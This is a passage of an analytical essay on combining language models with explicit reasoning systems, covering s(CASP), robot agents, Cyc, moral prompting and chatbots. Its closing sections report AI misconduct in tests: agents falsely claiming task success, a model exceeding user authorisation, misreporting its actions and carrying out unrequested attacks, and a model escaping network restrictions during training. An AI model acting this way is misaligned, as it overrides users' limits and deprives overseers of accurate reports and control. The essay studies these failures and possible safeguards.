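Lenat and Marcus wanted to join language models to Cyc. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, propose a simpler partner, a freely available program called s(CASP). It starts from the question and works backwards to the facts that would answer it, and the steps it takes also serve as the explanation. One of their examples has two rules, in which ":-" means "if" and "ab" means "abnormal":

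    flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
    ab(X) :- penguin(X).

If someone asks whether a bird called Tweety flies, s(CASP) searches for evidence that Tweety is abnormal, finds none, and answers yes. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, the answer changes to no. A related family of learning programs can derive such rules, including the exception, from a few examples of birds, so people don't have to write them by hand.

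Besides negation as failure, s(CASP) has a stricter "not", which requires proof that a statement is false. A hospital could require proof that a patient has no penicillin allergy, instead of accepting a blank in her file. A programmer can also add constraints. For example, a rule that nothing can be in two rooms at once would expose the contradiction about Jack's remote.

In a combined system, a language model translates the user's words into such statements, s(CASP) reasons with them, and the model translates the result back into English. Suppose Anna writes, "I don't think I've ever reacted to penicillin." The model could translate this to mean either that she has no allergy or only that she doesn't know of one. If the translation is wrong, s(CASP) will produce a valid proof of a dangerous conclusion. Someone can trace the error to the mistaken statement, but only by reading the proof and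 comparing it with what Anna wrote.

In a chatbot that Tudor and colleagues describe, s(CASP) moves the conversation from *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can* because Leonardo DiCaprio is in both, and anyone can check that reasoning. In another example, the language model also supplies the conclusion, stating that a Batman film is relevant to *Titanic* because the hero sacrifices himself. This statement looks like a logical fact, but it is only as reliable as the language model.

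Tudor and colleagues mostly argue from what s(CASP) can do. *Recover* (2024) reports results for a related design, in which explicit rules check whether a simulated robot has achieved each step, and a language model writes a new plan when it hasn't. The paper compares the rules with a language model doing the same check, but only on cases in which the system had already identified the failure. The language model detected about half of these failures. The rules detected all of them, but the choice of cases made that result almost certain.

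The new plans were less reliable. After a failure, the robot completed 59 per cent of the easy tasks and 33 per cent of the complex ones. The model often wrote plans for a robot with two arms, even when its prompt specified one arm. A rule against holding two objects at once could reject such a plan, but the system would still need a better plan.

An experimenter could locate the weak point in a pipeline like this by replacing the model's translation with a careful human one and, in a separate test, replacing the solver with the language model. The first change can make a large difference. Sharma's pronoun program, for example, did far better with human translations than with automatic ones.

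### A language model in charge of a robot

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) puts the language model at the centre and borrows the surrounding structure from older cognitive architectures. Its framework, CoALA, describes an agent by its working and long-term memories, its possible actions, and the repeating loop of planning and execution in which it chooses the next action. Some actions are internal, such as retrieving a memory, and others affect the world.

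They justify this with an analogy between language models and production rules. In its earliest form, a production rule rewrites a string of symbols, for example turning XYZ into XWZ. A language model likewise takes a text X and extends it to XY, with a probability P(Y | X) for each possible continuation Y. Developers can chain such steps. Given a question Q, a search adds an observation O and the model adds an answer A:

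Q → QO → QOA

Sumers and colleagues suggest that methods for choosing between rules could therefore help control language models. The analogy is weaker when information is missing. Soar detects when none of its rules apply, but a language model can continue any text, so an agent built around one needs another way to detect that it lacks the information to choose an action. CoALA is a framework for describing and designing agents, and Sumers and colleagues did not test whether following it improves the agents.

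In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this general kind and tested it on a simulated robot in a two-room home. The model could call tools to look around, move, and grab and place objects. It had a scratchpad for plans and a searchable memory of its reports on earlier tasks. The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on separate shelves. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them.

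| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 runs | 44.4% of 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 | 100% of 16 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 | 66.2% of 320 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 | 75.5% of 306 |

Claude's perfect score comes from only 16 runs, and a model that succeeded 83 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of matching it. The simulation also made the task easier, because the agent received the objects' positions as text and the gripper only had to get close to an object to hold it.

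The models often reported success when they had failed. DeepSeek reported success every time, including after about 75 failed swaps. Sometimes a model declared the task finished without starting it. The agent stores its own verdict with each memory, so it can later retrieve a failed plan labelled as a success. Shaji and colleagues suggest that a person or a separate program should check the result before the agent stores it.

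Memory had no clear effect on success, even though every run started with the objects in the same places and an agent could mostly repeat the steps of an earlier success. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly with more memories, while Qwen got slightly better at the first task and worse at the second. Memory did reduce the number of tool calls. For instance, many of the models took "put all the objects away" literally and tried to shelve a large television, which most people would know not to try. Remembering that failure could keep the agent from trying again.

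This comparison of runs with and without memories is the closest the study comes to an ablation. Shaji and colleagues leave comparison with other cognitive architectures to future work, so their results show that a language model can run such a design, but not that the design is good.

Newer agents control real robots. In *SOLVE* (2026), an agent makes a short test stroke before drawing, looks at the ink and adjusts the pen's height by millimetres. It also won all five endgames it played against a person in Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five in a row. Five games is a small sample, but this behaviour is much more advanced than moving a simulated mug.

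However, these agents can be slow and expensive. *ReSkill* (2026) cites a separate study in which GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.5 to 18.6 seconds per call, and each successful episode cost between $1.96 and $36.40. This gives designers a reason to store solutions as rules or programs, even if the model would have chosen the right action anyway.

### Old mechanisms in new agents

Fan and Lan found older mechanisms in newer agents, including memories that change with experience, recovery from failure, and ways of learning new skills. One system, KnowNo, asks for help when its uncertainty is too high, which partly answers the problem of the dog's missing weight.

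Besides Soar's chain from impasse to stored rule, they identify four combinations that no system in their review has put together:

- ACT-R's activation, retrieval times and learned utilities, all working together.
- LIDA's competition and broadcast, with the outcome changing which ideas get in next time.
- Intentions that an agent keeps until there is a specific reason to reconsider them, with a monitoring process that can change the method in the meantime.
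- Uncertainty that controls how much computing an agent spends, when it interrupts itself and when it stops.

The last combination would be relevant to Shaji and colleagues' robot, which could look at the shelves again before ending the task if it was unsure whether it had swapped the mug and the cube. A second look doesn't require a cognitive architecture, though, so an experiment should compare the full mechanism with that simple fix.

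Fan and Lan recommend this kind of test, with the closest existing system as the baseline. They dropped a sixth candidate from their list after finding that a recent system, GraSP, already selects skills, checks and repairs them, and falls back on another method if they fail. Checking existing systems in this way helps researchers avoid reviving old ideas that engineers have already reinvented.

### Moral theories in the prompt

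For ethics, researchers have mostly tried a much simpler combination, in which the explicit part is instructions in the prompt. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters on four sets of moral questions. They compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with three others. One asked for reasons before the verdict. Another told the model to use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values together with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and responsibilities within relationships. The last asked it to reason from first principles, meaning basic definitions and premises.

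| Prompt | Average gain in accuracy over a bare verdict |
|---|---|
| Reasons, then verdict | 3.6 points |
| Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 points |
| First principles | 7.3 points |

In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, prompts that only asked for reasons produced nearly as much benefit as prompts that added values and an ethical theory, and the most successful prompt contained no ethical theory. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that explicit moral structure helps.

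The care-ethics prompt sometimes lowered accuracy. One of the four test sets, drawn from a collection called ETHICS, covers judgements about duties and rules. On this set, eight of the 12 models did worse with the care-ethics prompt than when asked only to give reasons, and average accuracy fell from 63.5 to 61.4 per cent. This makes sense, because care ethics gives less weight to general rules. A hospital that chose a prompt for its average score across the test sets might therefore get worse answers to the questions its rules cover.

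Hand-tuning may also have inflated the gains. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the pairing of Schwartz and care ethics from 32 combinations, and the first-principles prompt from six strategies, by trying them with two of the 12 models on the same four datasets. The winning pairing averaged 62.73 per cent and another pairing 62.33, a tiny difference given how much scores varied between datasets. They could have avoided this bias by choosing the prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

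The higher accuracy could also come from extra computation, because a model that works through first principles will probably write more than one that gives brief reasons. A control prompt could test this by asking for an equally long answer without specifying a method. It is unclear how far higher accuracy means better ethical judgment. GPT-4 wrote the original labels for the largest dataset, and people then validated them, so a model could score well on it by agreeing with GPT-4.

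In a final experiment, the researchers trained the smallest model on reasoning written by much larger ones, and its accuracy improved on three of the datasets. But it also trained on up to 40,000 examples from each. Training another copy on the same examples with only the verdicts would show how much the written reasoning contributed.

A prompt gives much weaker control than a rule in an architecture, because nothing forces the model to follow the prompt. The hybrid version of Delphi had a procedure for discarding conflicting judgements. With a prompt, a model's stated reasons can include care and responsibility even if it reached its verdict some other way.

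## Records from practical use

An experiment usually lasts hours or weeks, and its designers choose the tasks. A program that people use for years runs into cases nobody chose, and someone has to keep paying for it. But records of use rarely include a control group. If a hospital installs a program and then recruits patients for its studies faster, the improvement may come from the program, or from the staff having tidied up the medical records to get it running.

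Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, has one of the longest records of any attempt to give a machine common sense. It is a knowledge base with its own reasoning programs, not a cognitive architecture. Lenat argued in a 1991 paper with Edward Feigenbaum that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated control structure beyond those already known. Cyc's history is therefore mainly evidence about writing common sense down by hand.

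### Contexts, defaults and arguments

Cyc contains the statement that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, points out that some statements of this kind are wrong during heart surgery. Cyc therefore assigns its statements to contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that everyone can see and there is enough light. A context for total darkness can include the statement that you cannot see anything. This doesn't conflict with the first statement, because the two rest on different assumptions. To use a statement from another context, Cyc has to add to it any assumptions the two contexts don't share. In the dark, the first statement becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses".

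Contexts also help Cyc's staff deal with contradictions. When a new entry seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it. According to Lenat and Marcus, that person can often resolve the conflict by assigning the two statements to separate contexts, such as the years in which each was true. This takes skilled labour. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to find the right one.

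Within a context, nearly every statement in Cyc holds only by default. Lenat's team originally gave each statement a numerical certainty. They abandoned the numbers because dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules, and a difference in the fourth decimal place could determine which rule took precedence. Cyc now uses numbers only where someone has real statistics. Otherwise, a person can state that one claim is less likely than another, and Cyc compares the arguments for and against an answer.

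Lenat and Marcus give the example of someone who sees their daughter take her first step. To work out whether the parent is smiling, Cyc can reason as follows:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the parent loves her.
2. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
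4. People smile when something makes them happy.

If this happens at a funeral, a rule that people seldom smile at funerals would be a counterargument, and Cyc would need a reason to prefer one argument to the other. Lenat and Marcus mention that people tend to favour recent arguments over stale ones and experts' arguments over novices', but neither preference would help here, so someone would have to add a rule about children at funerals.

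Such chains are slow to find when millions of statements could supply the next step, so Cyc has 1,100 specialised reasoners. Each bids by estimating how long it will take, and Cyc interrupts any that overrun. Some came from practical projects. When Cyc gave correct answers too slowly, its staff showed its reasoning to people who did the job quickly, asked how they avoided the long route, and programmed the shortcut. One project on chemical reactions led to a reasoner that balances equations. This is a sensible way to gain speed, but it means a new subject may still need its own experts and programming, however much common sense Cyc already has.

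### Size, cost and forecasts

By 1995, about 100 person-years of work on Cyc had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten statements. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* puts the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. These figures are estimates from scattered talks, papers and press reports, because Cycorp, the company that owns Cyc, is private. The cost figure adds little to the labour figure, since it works out to 100,000 dollars per person-year.

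The number of rules is a poor measure of knowledge. Lenat called it a red herring because one general rule can replace a million specific ones, as the Linnaean rule did for living things. It is also unclear how much thought went into each rule. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, or eight minutes for each of 30 million rules. Cyc's staff had once estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes, including testing. Either the work became much faster or most of the later rules were much simpler.

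Lenat planned to write only part of Cyc's knowledge by hand, which he called priming the pump. He expected that Cyc would at some point know enough to learn from ordinary text. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" and said that most of the knowledge still to be added was specialised, such as finance or oncology.

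| When | What Lenat expected or claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1990 | Cyc would know enough to learn by reading by about 1995 | In 1995 he had high hopes for this in the next ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 |
| 2016 | Cyc's general knowledge was largely complete | In 2023 people still checked each new rule by hand |

These missed deadlines count against the plan itself, because its economics depended on when Cyc would start to teach itself. Cyc was held back by much the same problem that defeated Sharma's pronoun program, translating English into formal statements. Lenat had expected a large store of common sense to solve this problem, but language models have since made far more progress on it without such a store.

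### What customers used it for

Lenat's 1995 article describes a prototype that checked databases for violations of common sense, such as employees recorded as hired before they were born. By 2016, the company Lucid was selling Cyc. MIT Technology Review reports that Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that would let doctors find patients for clinical studies by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). The system was meant to show the reasoning behind each selection.

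Lucid was also working with banks. In one case, the system flagged possible insider dealing because an old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. This inference uses common sense, and an ordinary database search would probably have missed the connection, but it is a weak reason to suspect anyone. The report doesn't say whether the two had done anything wrong, or how many innocent people the system flagged for the same reason.

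Cyc's reported success in predicting terrorism is also weak evidence without a list of all its predictions. In 2003, the press credited Cyc with predicting that terrorists might send anthrax through the post, but it had also suggested that a thousand trained dolphins might carry explosives to the Hoover Dam.

The best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful is Lenat's account of the Cleveland project in a 2019 talk. He said that the project needed 120,000 new statements, about half a per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the statements Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions had been there already. Even if this is right, it does not prove that the answers depended on those statements, or that a simpler program would have failed. At least one former employee suspected that some customers would have done better with software built for their own field. Neither account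 is strong evidence, because the employee was anonymous and Lenat had a company to promote. By 2012, Cyc was only one part of a larger database system at the clinic, which makes its contribution harder to isolate.

The clinic could have settled much of this fairly cheaply by running the same requests through Cyc with and without its general knowledge, then having doctors count the suitable patients each version found and missed. No such comparison seems to have been published. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who sympathise with Cyc's aims, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do.

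### Whether Cyc failed

Liu concludes that Cyc has failed to reach intellectual maturity, may never reach it, and shows no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus took a milder view in a tribute he wrote when Lenat died in 2023, calling Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" and describing it as a groundbreaking experiment that never fully came together. He thought researchers would need a different path to the same goal. He also quoted the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who saw Cyc as the first demonstration that symbolic representations and reasoning could scale to significant portions of common sense.

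Marcus and Forbus were not answering Liu, who wrote two years later. Both had reasons to be generous, since Marcus was Lenat's friend and co-author, and Forbus's group had used Cyc's representations for decades. But that use is itself a small success for Cyc, which supplied the background facts for MoralDM, a system Forbus helped to build.

Liu seems to be right by Lenat's own standard, a system that would go on to learn what people know and then do its own research. Forbus's claim is more modest and can also be true. But "significant portions" is vague, and it is hard to say how large the portions are without a published evaluation.

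Marcus also points out that very few AI companies have lasted as long as Cycorp. Its survival shows that some customers thought the service worth paying for, but they may not have been paying for common sense, since many firms make a living from connecting databases. The record also can't show whether Lenat's plan would have worked with ten times the budget, or whether the same people would have achieved more by working on language first.

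### Tutors and simulated pilots

Cognitive architectures have been used in a few narrow fields. The best-known products of ACT-R are programs that teach school mathematics. They contain production rules for solving a problem correctly and for making common mistakes. Suppose a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25. The correct rule subtracts 5 from both sides, giving 3x = 15. A rule for a common mistake adds 5 to the right-hand side instead, giving the pupil's 3x = 25, so the program can explain that particular mistake instead of just marking the line wrong.

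Tutoring suits ACT-R because its designers set out to model people, including their mistakes, and a program that can reproduce a pupil's mistake makes a better tutor. Algebra is also an unusually convenient subject because every step is right or wrong, a few rules cover each exercise, and the pupil types in symbols that need no interpretation.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested one of these tutors in a large trial that randomly assigned schools to the new course or their usual one. The trial had a control group, which Cyc's record lacks. But the new course included a textbook and teacher training as well as the software, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package. To find out what ACT-R's theory of memory and skill contributed, researchers would have to compare the tutor with software that set the same exercises but gave less specific feedback.

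Soar's main practical use has been in military simulation, where it has flown simulated aircraft in training exercises. Armed forces write down much of what a pilot should do in a given situation, so programmers have less to guess. The simulator can also pass on the positions of other aircraft as data, so Soar doesn't have to recognise them by sight. The agent still needs to react to surprises and switch between goals, and its decision cycle is designed to do this.

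These are successes for explicit design, and they lasted longer than most research projects. They offer little support for the claim about common sense, because in both fields the system is given most of what a common-sense system would have to work out for itself. For example, a simulated pilot needs to know when to break off an attack, but it doesn't have to infer that a colleague who has been quiet since a funeral is grieving.

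### Software that offers comfort

For empathy, the most relevant products are mental health chatbots. Woebot used scripted dialogues. People wrote the lines in advance, and the program chose between them based on the user's answers. Therabot uses a generative model to compose each reply. Neither is a cognitive architecture, but the difference between them resembles the one between explicit design and learning. A scripted chatbot can send only lines its writers approved, which is reassuring if a user mentions suicide, but it has no suitable reply when a user brings up something the writers never considered.

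Researchers ran randomised trials of Woebot, a scripted chatbot, in 2017 and Therabot, a generative one, in 2025. The two results can't be compared directly because the comparison groups were too different. Woebot's received an electronic book about depression, while Therabot's went on a waiting list. If people on a waiting list improved by 1 point on some scale, people given the book by 3, and people using either chatbot by 5, Woebot would show an advantage of 2 points and Therabot an advantage of 4, although they worked equally well. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to one chatbot or the other could show which approach helps more.

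Woebot's app closed in 2025. The closure alone does not show that its scripts failed, because a health app can close over regulation, funding or competition while still helping its users.

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles use a general-purpose one, without a therapist or a trial protocol. It is hard to tell from records of use whether this is good for them. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may be making them lonely, or lonely people may be using it more. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Participants still chose how long to use the chatbot each day, so the experiment did not separate the effect of heavy use from the reasons for it.

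There are also reports of serious harm, including lawsuits by parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths. A lawsuit contains allegations, and one case cannot show how common such harm is. Trials are too small to show this either. If none of 300 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, or up to 10,000 people among a million users. For rare harms, large and honestly kept records of use are more informative than any trial researchers are likely to run.

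### Good judgement and bad conduct

A model's high scores on moral questions are weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, during the company's own testing, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking back and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

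The model had also improved at persisting with difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* likewise describes the model as more capable at complex tasks but worse at keeping to its users' limits.

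Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show the gap between judgement and conduct more clearly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports on simulated exercises by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but the institute gave it a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

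In those runs, then, Astra had identified the limit. Its behaviour resembles that of the smaller reasoning models that mention a missing fact and then answer anyway, though the consequences could be far worse. The institute had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra might have acted differently if it treated the situation as real, so the percentages do not estimate how often the released product would misbehave. They show that a model's correct statement of the rules is poor evidence that it will follow them.

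### Whether explicit rules would have helped

In some of the tests, Astra's instructions included an explicit rule that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, but this rule was only text in the model's context. In Soar, by contrast, the agent takes an action only if a production rule proposes it. Developers can get a similar effect with a language model by putting a separate program between the model and its tools to refuse any action that is not on a list.

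Astra excused an action by saying that nothing explicitly forbade it. The first condition in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's double-effect prover has the same form, since it holds whenever the program cannot prove a prohibition. Their later conditions might still stop a harmful act, but only if somebody has described the harm. A program that allows whatever it cannot prove to be wrong would repeat Astra's mistake every time. A program that blocks whatever it cannot prove to be allowed would be safer, but it would also block harmless steps that nobody thought to list. Asking the user about each of them would undo much of the benefit of a persistent agent.

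A barrier outside the model can also have gaps. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during its training, found a case that the designers of its explicit network restrictions had missed, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

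A model's inaccurate reports of its actions may be easier to deal with, because ordinary software can log every use of a tool. A user could then read the log instead of relying on the model's account. This requires no cognitive architecture. The log would show what the model did but not why, which matters if an action looks innocent by itself.

OpenAI has chosen to work mainly on the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI has also conceded that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Such training could make violations rarer, but it doesn't guarantee against them as a working barrier does. It is probably sensible to use both training and a barrier.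 Nobody appears to have published a test of Astra with and without an explicit rule layer, so we can only guess how much such a layer would have prevented.

There is no record of an explicit ethical reasoner in a comparable job either. In the bachelor's thesis *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine studies that built moral reasoning into a cognitive architecture or something similar, leaving out any that used neural networks. Each study used a different architecture, and none used a standard benchmark. Some of the agents can refuse a human command on moral grounds, which is a useful ability here, but their choices are very limited, and one agent's only decision is which of two coloured keys to fetch.

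Six of the nine studies aimed to build moral agents rather than model human judgement. Hajdas found a dedicated evaluation in only one of these six, in which 64 people rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging a conversational agent seemed. No one has yet tested such a system on a long task where it has powerful tools and a good reason to break its rules.
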